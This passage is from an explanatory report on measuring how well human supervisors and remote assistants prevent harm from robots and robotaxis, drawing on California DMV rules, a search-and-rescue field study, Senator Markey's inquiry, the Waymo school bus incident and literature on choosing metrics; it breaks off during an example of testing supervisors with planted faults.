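Disengagement counts depended partly on judgement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition, which covered failures of the technology and cases in which safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. A company that told its drivers to take over near every school could therefore report more disengagements than one that told them to wait, even if it had better cars.

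For driverless cars, the definition covered cases in which safety required someone to deactivate the technology. Nearly half of the 9 million miles were driverless. A company's rate could therefore change when it moved its testing to driverless cars, simply because a driver was no longer on board to take over as a precaution.

California dropped the requirement for these reports in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) reports that some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the next few months.

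California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because companies had to report every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. This requirement is broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper, so companies may not all have been counting the same thing. The department was also responding to stakeholders who considered it burdensome to report deactivations unrelated to safety.

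Companies must now report, among other things, each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the car from driving reliably. This removes many interventions from the count that had little to do with danger. But a driver who fails to respond to a malfunction still lowers the count. The new figure also leaves out precautionary takeovers, some of which may have prevented an accident.

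The rules also require reports of hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car, while driving itself, brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h). Sensors can record this without anyone judging whether the situation was dangerous. But if a car should have braked and didn't, there is no braking to report. And if the test driver takes over and brakes hard to avoid hitting a pedestrian, the event may not count, because the car is no longer driving itself.

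### Comparing harm with and without a supervisor

A better test is to compare the total harm when the same robots do the same tasks with and without a supervisor. The total has to include any harm that the interventions cause, which could be considerable. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, cite earlier work in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

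Such tests are hard to carry out in public because it would be wrong to leave a dangerous robot unsupervised around people. Comparing robots already in service can mislead. If a company assigns its supervisors to the busiest streets, the supervised robots may have more accidents even though the supervisors prevent many.

One alternative is to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, as Jiang and colleagues did with their tunnel robots. This works well in a tunnel, where the surroundings don't move, but on a street the simulation would also have to predict whether a pedestrian would have stepped back. Another is to use a closed course with people standing by to prevent serious damage, as Robinson and colleagues did.

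### Sixteen search-and-rescue missions

Robinson and colleagues modelled their missions on a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which robots search underground spaces for objects such as ropes, drills and dummies that represent survivors. The comparison uses 12 of the 16 missions they describe. The other four were earlier runs in caves, all with a supervisor.

The missions took place over three days on an outdoor test site in Brisbane, with a different layout each day. Each mission lasted 30 minutes and had 16 hidden objects. Teams of three or four robots, some on tracks and some on four legs, explored the site. Two highly experienced supervisors each did one pair of missions per day. In the first mission of each pair, the supervisor could redirect the robots or teleoperate them. In the second, the supervisor had to let the robots explore by themselves, but still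 checked the objects they reported because they raised many false alarms.

| Pair of missions | Objects found with a supervisor directing | Objects found by the robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total (of 96) | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects the supervisor confirmed just after time ran out in mission 8. The supervised teams also covered 11% more ground (17,714 square metres compared with 15,937).

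Most of the advantage comes from one pair of missions. In mission 5, the supervisor helped the robots past a narrow gap, but in mission 6 they got stuck there and missed a large part of the course. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72. Human direction therefore helped a great deal when the robots were stuck and made little difference otherwise. The supervisors came to a similar conclusion. After watching the robots work alone, they said they trusted them more and would intervene less.

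The evidence on safety is much weaker. The robots had two safety events with a supervisor directing them and three without, in about 1,100 minutes of robot time in each condition. With a supervisor, one robot fell into a ditch, and an observer stopped another on a steep ramp before it could fall. When the robots explored alone, one got caught on equipment, one fell over and one pulled at temporary fencing.

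Robinson and colleagues describe the difference as a 34% reduction in the rate of emergency stops. But a result at least this favourable would occur about half the time even if the supervisor had no effect. There were so few stops that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% fewer with a supervisor to nearly six times as many.

In both conditions, a safety observer followed each robot and could press an emergency stop, so the robots were never truly unsupervised. One supervisor said, "I really don't concentrate too much on the safety aspects", because other people were watching. The study therefore measures what a person adds by directing the search. It can't show how much harm a remote supervisor would prevent with nobody on site.

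The supervisors did see opportunities to prevent harm. One thought he could have moved the robot that fell in mission 2 away from the grass before it got into trouble. But they admitted they might not know about every danger. After a supervised mission with no emergency stops, the same supervisor said only that the robots had stayed out of danger as far as he knew.

Human input also caused delays. When the supervisors directed the robots, they took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a newly detected object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots explored alone. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. These delays could matter if the object were an injured person.

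However, some of this difference may come from the order of the missions. The supervised mission always came first, so by the second one the supervisor had already seen the course and many of the objects, which would make the objects quicker to check. The supervisors also rated the missions they directed as significantly more demanding, and in the last pair of missions the robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner by themselves.

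The clearest case of harm came from a cave run outside the experiment. The supervisors lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy and took over, causing robots to roll over and damage their hardware. A count of interventions would include this takeover along with interventions that helped.

### Estimating the benefit step by step

When a direct comparison has too few accidents to settle the matter, researchers can estimate the benefit from the steps that a supervisor must complete. Suppose that supervisors notice 90% of dangerous faults, judge 95% of those correctly, and handle 80% of the correctly judged ones in time. The share of faults they stop is:

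0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.684, or about 68%

The success rate at each step looks respectable, but supervisors still fail to stop almost a third of the faults. Of 1,000 faults, they miss 100, misjudge 45 and respond too late to 171. Better judgement could stop at most 45 more faults, while faster responses could stop up to 171.

Each percentage has to refer to the faults that passed the previous step, which is easy to get wrong when combining results from different experiments. For example, supervisors might respond in time to 95% of faults in a test where an alarm signals each one. Using that figure would raise the result to 81%. But supervisors who have to find a fault themselves often notice it later, which leaves them less time to respond.

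The product of the three percentages is also less precise than it looks. If each percentage came from a test with 100 faults, the product's 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 77%.

Stopping 68% of dangerous faults reduces harm by less than 68% if some interventions cause accidents. In a hypothetical fleet of robots, 100 faults a year would each injure one person without supervision. The supervisors stop 68 of them, which leaves 32 injuries. But they also intervene needlessly 5,000 times, and one in 200 of these interventions injures someone, for example because a vehicle behind runs into the robot. That adds 25 injuries, for a total of 57, so supervision reduces injuries by 43%.

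Now suppose that better software cuts the number of faults to 20 a year, while the supervisors behave as before. They stop about 14 of the faults, which leaves six injuries, but their needless interventions still cause 25. The total is 31 injuries, compared with 20 without supervisors, so the supervisors now cause more injuries than they prevent, even though their hit rate hasn't changed. A company therefore has to repeat the comparison as its robots improve, and has to know how often needless interventions cause harm.

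### What a record without accidents can prove

Companies may cite a long period without injuries as evidence that their robots are safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the period is compared with the expected time between injuries.

If supervised robots have worked for 30,000 hours without injuring anyone, one can say with 95% confidence only that the true injury rate is below about one per 10,000 hours. At that rate, one would expect three injuries in 30,000 hours, and the chance of having none, if injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, is e⁻³, or about 5%. More generally, the 95% upper limit after a period without injuries is about three divided by the number of hours. A single injury in the 30,000 hours would raise the limit to about one per 6,300 hours.

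Song and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of task, model and training data. Even if a robot completed all 20 without a collision, its true collision rate could still be as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)).

The calculation is also valid only if future hours resemble past ones. Hours on quiet pavements provide little evidence about a busy junction, and a major software update can make the old record irrelevant. If a fleet gets such an update every few months, it may never collect enough hours with one version to support a strong claim.

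Showing that supervision makes a difference takes far longer than setting an upper limit. Suppose that robots cause one injury per 10,000 hours without a supervisor and half as many with one. An experiment would need nearly half a million hours in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A fleet of 100 robots working 12 hours a day would take about a year to complete each condition, and around 70 injuries would occur during the experiment.

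Hours of operation are also a poor measure of how much a supervisor has been tested. If the robots made ten dangerous errors in the 30,000 hours and the supervisor stopped all ten, one could say with 95% confidence that the supervisor stops at least 74% of such errors (0.05^(1/10)). If the robots made no dangerous errors, the record would be just as clean, but it would not show how often the supervisor stops them.

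## What do companies and regulators measure once robots are in service?

Robots in service build up far longer records than any experiment can, and robotaxis are among the best documented. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's cars drive more than four million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Companies and regulators publish crash counts, staff numbers and network delays for robotaxis, but these figures don't show how often remote staff give dangerous advice.

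### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven developers of self-driving vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In March, his office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on their answers. None of the seven disclosed how often staff help the vehicles.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo called it a trade secret. May Mobility replied that companies have no standard way to count sessions, so the numbers "could be misleading". Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes Missy Cummings, the engineer who ran the drone experiment on waiting times with Mitchell. She thinks companies withhold the numbers because they would show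 how far the cars are from true autonomy.

May Mobility has a point, since a count of requests is as ambiguous as a count of disengagements. But that ambiguity is a reason to publish the count with what happened after each request, rather than to publish nothing.

Motional did report one trend. About 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 this had fallen to about 6%. Motional presents this as progress, but the share could have fallen because obstacle sessions became rarer, because other sessions became more common, or both. If there were 1,000 sessions in 2022, about 900 concerned obstacles. If the number of other sessions then stayed at 100, obstacle sessions fell to about 6, and the cars needed far less help. If the total instead stayed at 1,000, obstacle sessions fell to 60 while other sessions rose to 940, and the cars needed the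 same amount of help as before.

The table combines the companies' letters with further answers they gave to Markey's staff.

| Company | One-way network delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? | How the company judges staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No | Efficiency and performance with its software |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No | Session records; managers watch live for accuracy |
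| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No | Completed sessions; time to connect and resolve |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No | Performance monitoring, without details |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph | Random audits of whether the action was correct |
| Waymo | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, but see below | Correctness and handling time |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | No | Tests, audits and live supervision |

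Markey had asked how long it takes for a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long it takes for the vehicle to act on the person's input. Both times are more useful to know than network delay. Waymo answered that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and gave exact figures only for transmission.

Markey's office treats the variation in delays as a safety concern and notes that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one. But if an exchange takes five seconds, moving the overseas staff to the United States would save only 0.2 seconds. The report also cites the 300 ms figure from research on remote driving, but acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Among the seven companies, delay matters most for Tesla, whose staff can steer, but Tesla did not disclose its delay. At 10 mph,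 a car travels 2.2 metres in 500 ms.

### Advice that the car can refuse

The companies argue that delays and human errors matter less than they seem to because the vehicle stays in control of the driving. According to Waymo's letter, an agent gives advice only when the car requests it, and the car can reject the advice. In one example from the letter, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car may also request help when it could confidently proceed without it, and it keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo says the car resolves a "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers, but gives no number.

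In its letter, Motional says its cars stop and send the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. The car then checks its surroundings again before moving. Aurora says in its letter that it designs its trucks to remain safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. In a letter asking the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistance may be an important safeguard.

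Unlike the other companies, Tesla lets its staff take over a car directly as a last resort. They can do this once the car has stopped or slowed to 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo's more limited tool lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. When Waymo wrote to Markey in February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

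Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, a point the company makes to rebut the idea that they are remote drivers. As a result, the share of unreported errors that the agents notice (w in the earlier formula) is close to zero by design.

The car can reject an agent's advice, which protects against some errors. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist itself. This safeguard is weaker when the car requests help because it can't interpret its sensor data, since it then has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Suppose agents answer 1 request in 100 wrongly. Cars that rejected 90% of the wrong answers would follow 1 wrong answer per 1,000 requests, while cars that rejected 20% would follow 8. Waymo says it checks in every software release that the car rejects unsafe paths as designed, but its letter doesn't include a rejection rate.

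### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43. Human Progress (2026), a website that collects evidence of progress, takes this as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input.

The ratio measures staffing rather than fan-out, so it doesn't prove this. Waymo did not publish how long its cars run without help or how long each interaction takes. The 3,000 cars include some that are parked or charging. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 1,330 miles per car. If the cars average 15 mph, about half are moving at any given moment, or about 23 per agent.

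How much help these cars need depends on how busy the agents are. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds and all 70 agents answer requests.

| Share of time agents are busy | Requests answered per hour | Requests answered per ride | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 840 | 0.35 | About 230 |
| 50% | 4,200 | 1.8 | About 45 |

With the same 70 agents and 3,000 cars, agents help on at most about one ride in three in one row and nearly twice per ride in the other. The table excludes requests that the car resolved before anyone answered, which Waymo says are the majority, so the cars may have sent many more requests in both cases.

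Some of the 70 agents belong to an event response team that deals with collisions, the police and towing. The system sends each request only to an agent with the right certificate, so a difficult request could wait for one of the few people qualified to answer it while other agents are idle.

Zoox says it tracks how busy its agents are in real time, which is a more informative measure. If they become too busy, it brings in more staff, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. This takes account of the harm that high workload can do, but Zoox did not disclose how busy agents must be before it acts.

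### The wrong answer in Austin

The school bus incident of 12 January 2026 is the best-documented case of a remote agent giving a robotaxi wrong information. The Waymo car stopped and sent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. According to the NTSB, this happened in daylight and clear weather, and human drivers were also passing the bus illegally. After the Waymo car stopped, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. Another, travelling in the Waymo car's direction, passed the bus before the agent replied. When the Waymo car drove on, the car behind it followed.

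The Waymo car could have rejected the agent's answer but didn't. Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The case shows that the safeguard can fail on a question the car can't resolve itself, but one case can't show how often this happens.

Markey's office also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. A delay seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on. A picture half a second old should have shown much the same scene, although poor image quality could have hidden the signals.

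Most of the usual measures would have missed the agent's mistake or even counted it as a success:

| Measure | What it would have recorded |
|---|---|
| Crashes and injuries | Nothing, because nobody crashed |
| Requests per mile | One request, the same as after a correct answer |
| Network delay | Transmission times, whatever the answer was |
| Handling time | A request dealt with |
| Advice rejected by the car | Nothing, because the car followed the advice |
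| Correctness of answers | An error, if a reviewer compared this answer with the video |
| Illegal passes of school buses | A violation, but not whether the car or the agent caused it |

Waymo measures correctness, and its team leads review a sample of events. How well this works depends on which events they review. Suppose a team answers 10,000 requests a month and gets 10 of them dangerously wrong. If reviewers check 200 at random, they have about an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten. They would do better to check every answer that let a car move near a school bus, a pedestrian or a railway crossing.

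In 2025, Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that the company's policies and practices followed the AVSC guidance. The audit is evidence of sound training and procedures, but it doesn't measure how often trained agents are wrong.

The January incident was one of those the school district reported. Its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arms, so the district had evidence that did not come from the car, the agent or the company. There may be no such evidence when a robotaxi breaks a rule that is less closely monitored.

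### Did the software fix work?

Waymo had recalled its cars for how they behaved around school buses a month before the agent's wrong answer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus and then drove on while its signals were still on. Every affected car had the new software by the time Waymo filed the report.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars to determine whether this remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, the car moved off while a pupil was crossing the street.

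The regulator is also looking for the causes of the later incidents, which matters because the Austin case involved both the software and a person's answer to a query from the car. Better detection of bus signals would help if it made the query unnecessary or let the car reject a wrong answer, but would do little if the car still relied on the answer.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a penalty, and few school buses run in summer. The number of stopped school buses the cars encountered would be more useful. If they had encountered 3,000 without a violation, we could be 95% confident that they illegally pass fewer than about one in 1,000. If they had encountered only 100 without a violation, the limit would be about one in 33.

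The investigators have not determined the cause either. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another illegal pass in Austin on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### When many cars need help at once

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that a spike in these requests had created a backlog. Some cars stood still in the street while waiting for a response.

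HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its service, staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars, and one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. These figures need some caution because HeadTopics is a news aggregator and its account of the Austin incident misstates the agent's question.

The earlier queueing example assumed that robots get into trouble independently. A power cut breaks this assumption because it affects hundreds of cars within minutes. Suppose 70 agents can each answer two requests a minute, or 140 in total. If cars send 200 requests a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent. On an ordinary day with 70 requests a minute, the same agents would be busy half the time and cars would hardly have to wait.

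Waymo says it plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage. Such records are a good guide to demand on a busy Friday evening, but not during a rare power grid failure. To show whether staffing is adequate for an emergency, a company would need to report the longest waits and how many cars were blocking a road at the time, as well as the average response time.

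The blackout also shows that a stopped car can cause harm. Stopping protects the passengers and anyone in front of the car, and it is usually the right response when the software cannot determine how to proceed. But a car stopped in a junction can delay an ambulance on its way to a patient, and a count of collisions would not include this harm.

### What crash reports leave out

Markey also asked the companies to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss. Nuro reported 1.7 million autonomous miles without an incident in which it was at fault. That figure does not show whether remote staff contributed to any other incidents. Aurora answered that its staff only give advice. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

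US companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Zoox says its public crash descriptions would mention any part played by its remote staff. These reports could eventually make it possible to count crashes that occurred while remote staff were driving or after they gave bad advice. Calculating a crash rate would also require the total number of times staff drove or advised the cars. This missing total matters most for Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars.

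Crash reports are also filed only after a crash, so a database of collisions would not include the wrong answer in Austin. Adding near misses and traffic violations would capture some of these cases, if investigators recorded whether a remote agent was involved.

A remote agent can also become involved only after the harm has occurred. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a pupil, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. A company could reasonably judge that agent by how quickly help was on its way. But Waymo says in its letter that it does not design requests to remote assistance for avoiding collisions in real time, so the agent's response does not show whether a person could have prevented the impact.

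Waymo's main evidence of safety is that, over their first 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If the comparison is fair, it is strong evidence about the service as a whole. It doesn't show how much the remote staff contributed, because the cars had help from them throughout.

### What the rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from 20 January 2027 and contains some of the most specific requirements for supervising mobile robots, such as driverless farm machines. If a machine needs a supervisory function, the supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of how it is moving and working, and must receive alerts about dangerous situations that require intervention. The supervisor may stop or start the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and state, but may not control it in any other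 way. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

These requirements cover the first step in preventing harm, which is getting the evidence to the supervisor, and part of the last step, which is giving the supervisor a command that works. They don't set a maximum response time, a maximum number of machines per supervisor or a minimum share of dangerous situations that the supervisor must catch. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirements with an excellent display and still leave one person in charge of too many machines.

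Article 14 of the EU's AI Act more broadly requires designers to make high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it, and must remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 sets no hit rate, response time or number of robots per supervisor. It largely does not apply directly to road vehicles because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval rules.

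Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026, including for delay. Some individual permissions carry conditions. Zoox, for example, operates under a federal exemption that allows remote guidance and requires training and reporting. Zoox says its training also meets California's rules for remote staff.

Several proposals would add to this, though they deal with different problems:

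- The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a planned bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, network delay and reporting.
- A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which two members of the House of Representatives released in January 2026, would create a national database of crashes. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), companies would also report the miles they drive in commercial service every quarter.
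- In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed standard procedures for self-driving cars that encounter emergency crews, as Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, reports.

Crash and mileage reports would make the safety of whole fleets easier to compare. They would not show how well remote staff perform unless they also covered requests for help, wrong answers and delays in getting help. A limit on network delay would be easy to check, but it would not have prevented the mistake in Austin if the agent misread a clear picture.

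Human Progress writes that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, and have since relaxed the rule. An inspector can check such a ratio by counting people and cars, and it leaves more staff free when several cars need help at once. But it doesn't measure whether operators are paying attention. It may also require too many operators for cars that rarely need help and too few for cars that need constant watching.

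## How can the metrics themselves be tested?

Companies judge remote staff by handling times and audits, and researchers judge supervisors by questions, ratings and response times. These metrics need to be tested before anyone relies on them. Donmez, Pina and Cummings set out criteria for doing this in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*. A more direct test is to plant known errors and see whether supervisors catch them.

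### Four properties of a good metric

A reliable metric gives the same result when a researcher repeats the measurement under the same conditions, and it means the same thing for everyone. Self-ratings often fail this test. According to Donmez and colleagues, some people who rate their workload report the peak and others report the average. After a quiet shift with one frantic minute, one supervisor might answer 90 out of 100 and another 25. Donmez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which about half the participants rated their situation awareness by how much information they had attended to, and the other half by how much they thought they had overlooked. The time between an alert and a supervisor's command is more reliable because software measures it the same way for everyone.

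Construct validity is harder to achieve. Skin conductance fails as a measure of workload because it also rises with stress. Self-ratings of situation awareness fail because they measure how aware people believe they are. Asking people which robot is about to enter the road measures awareness better because the question has a right answer, but good answers to such questions predict performance only weakly.

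A sensitive metric changes when the quality it measures changes. Performance on the main task is an insensitive measure of workload, because people with spare capacity can handle extra work by trying harder. Suppose a supervisor catches every fault with two robots and still does so with four, but may have no spare capacity for a fifth. Measuring performance on a second task could reveal this before the supervisor starts to miss faults.

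Finally, measuring should not disturb the people or the task. Logging the supervisor's commands disturbs neither, but a head-mounted eye tracker can be uncomfortable enough to affect how people behave. Freezing the simulation to ask questions interrupts the work in a way that wouldn't happen on a real shift. Donmez and colleagues warn that this can also spoil other measurements from the same session, such as how well the mission went, so researchers should judge a set of metrics together.

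A metric can have some of these properties without the others. Software can time a supervisor's click reliably and without disturbing anyone, but a quick click does not show that the supervisor understood the problem.

### Choosing a set of metrics

*Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) divides metrics into five classes to help researchers choose between them.

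| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | How well the team achieves its goals | Targets correctly identified |
| Behaviour of the autonomous machine | How well the machine does its part | Accuracy, reliability, ease of use |
| Human behaviour | What the supervisor does and decides | Decision accuracy, how attention is divided |
| Precursors of human behaviour | The state that leads the supervisor to act in a certain way | Situation awareness, workload, fatigue |
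| Collaboration | How people and machines work together | Trust, mental models |

As a rule of thumb, they recommend using at least one metric from each class. A high mission score alone can hide a poor design that the supervisor has learned to compensate for.

Pina and colleagues then reviewed their own laboratory's experiments and found that they had not followed this rule. They had regularly measured mission effectiveness, reaction times and decision accuracy, but had neglected collaboration and how people divide their attention. Several of the metrics they collected also rose and fell together and so added little information. The team concluded that they had tended to choose popular metrics that were easy to collect.

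Participants also usually made too few errors for statistical analysis. Pina and colleagues therefore recommend measuring reaction times as well. But they found that times and errors tended to be uncorrelated, so reaction times can't replace the missing evidence about errors. An experiment on oversight has to include enough opportunities for error.

Collecting every available metric also makes false positives more likely. If a researcher compares two equally good displays on ten independent metrics, the chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

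The criteria also include practical questions. How close does the metric come to answering the main research question? How much does it add to the metrics already chosen? How much time and money does it take? (Predictive power is a further test, which Crandall and Cummings applied by using results from one team size to predict those of another.) To weigh the answers, Donmez and Cummings, in *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, proposed ranking metrics by benefit minus cost:

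benefit = sum of (weight of each benefit × how well the metric provides it)

cost = sum of (weight of each cost × how much of it the metric incurs)

Suppose a company is choosing between a workload questionnaire and a test with planted faults. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rates the questionnaire 0.2 for how closely it bears on safety and 0.1 for expense, and the planted faults 0.9 and 0.8. Each option's score is its weighted closeness minus its weighted expense. With a weight of 0.9 for closeness and 0.3 for expense, the planted faults score 0.81 − 0.24 = 0.57 and the questionnaire scores 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15. If the company swaps the weights, the questionnaire scores higher, at −0.03 against −0.45. The formula makes the company's priorities explicit, but it can't show whether they are right.

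Donmez and Cummings tried the method with 31 practitioners who had experience of experiments with people. Each first chose whether to measure workload in an imaginary drone experiment with a secondary task, NASA-TLX or pupil size. They then used two software tools to set the weights and ratings. Among the 15 who had to choose a single metric, one tool's result matched the person's first choice in 87% of cases and the other's in 73%. The other 16 could choose several metrics, and six of them misjudged how extra metrics affect the risk of a false positive. Most of the six indicated that more metrics would lower it. Donmez and Cummings suggest that the real value of such tools may be to remind researchers of criteria they would otherwise forget.

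### Do laboratory results carry over to real robots?

Simulation lets researchers create dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk, so it is often the only practical way to study rare failures. But a metric that works in a simulator may not work with real robots.

*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* directly compares how people work with robots in real and virtual settings. Participants guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of two patrolling robots, which sent video and raised an alert when they detected a "hacker". A hacker needed 30 seconds at a keyboard to take over a server. Participants also had to stop the servers from overheating. They could do some of the work from a monitoring room, but had to walk to a server to secure it. Half of the 28 participants worked in the real buildings and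 half in an on-screen copy with the same floor plans, which used each person's own walking speed. Everyone completed three 15-minute trials.

The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, trust or situation awareness. The difference in workload was less clear than the paper's abstract suggests, as it was not significant over all three trials (p = 0.17). In the last trial, workload was higher in the real buildings than on the screen (70 against 58 out of 100, p = 0.046), but mental demand was higher on the screen and physical demand was higher in the buildings.

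People also approached the task differently in the two versions. In the real buildings, most watched the screens from the monitoring room, and some described the robots as tools, such as security cameras or pagers. In the virtual version, more people patrolled and spoke of the robots as assistants. Situation awareness predicted performance in the virtual version, but there was no significant link in the real one. If this difference is real, an awareness test validated in a simulator might not be suitable for selecting supervisors for real robots.

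The paper concludes that virtual simulation approximates performance and general human factors well, but the evidence for this is weak. With 14 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. Scores for keeping hackers out averaged 0.88 in the real buildings and 0.91 in the virtual ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 lower to 0.09 higher in the virtual version. The task also tested only how well people dealt with hackers and heat, not whether they would catch a robot's own dangerous errors.

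This study also has features, common in laboratory work, that make its results harder to apply to a long shift. The trials were short, and the researchers kept asking participants what they were doing and why, which would help anyone stay alert. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study of airport baggage screeners under high workload. Their hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster and faster, whereas studies of vigilance tasks usually find that most of the drop comes early and performance then levels off. A company therefore can't apply a standard correction to the result of a 15-minute trial to predict performance over an eight-hour shift.

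The participants' average age was about 23, and they could earn a bonus for doing well. Many laboratory studies recruit students or other young adults, who may learn a new display quickly but have little experience with the robot or the job. In the tunnel experiment, novices intervened earlier and less successfully than experienced users, which suggests that inexperience matters. Experienced supervisors are harder to recruit, which is one reason studies of them are often small.

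Faults are also far more frequent in experiments than in service. In the experiment on safe sets, for example, robots failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. Researchers arrange frequent faults to save time. If a real robot makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, observing 100 errors would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work by one supervisor. With an arranged fault every ten minutes, it would take 17 hours. But people who see a fault every ten minutes expect the next one, so their hit rate will probably be higher than that of a supervisor who hasn't seen one for months.

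### Testing supervisors with planted faults

A tester can get enough faults without making them so obvious by planting them during normal work. The tester chooses a set of dangerous errors and decides the right response and deadline for each. The tester then inserts them at times the supervisor can't predict, and records whether the supervisor notices each one, judges it correctly and handles it in time. The tester should also include harmless events that look similar, since otherwise a supervisor who intervened at every opportunity would get a perfect score.

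Suppose a company plants 100 faults across its supervisors' shifts over several months:

| Step | Faults that passed | Share of those that passed the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | |
| Noticed | 85 | 85% |
| Judged correctly | 78 | 92% |
| Handled in time | 66 | 85% |

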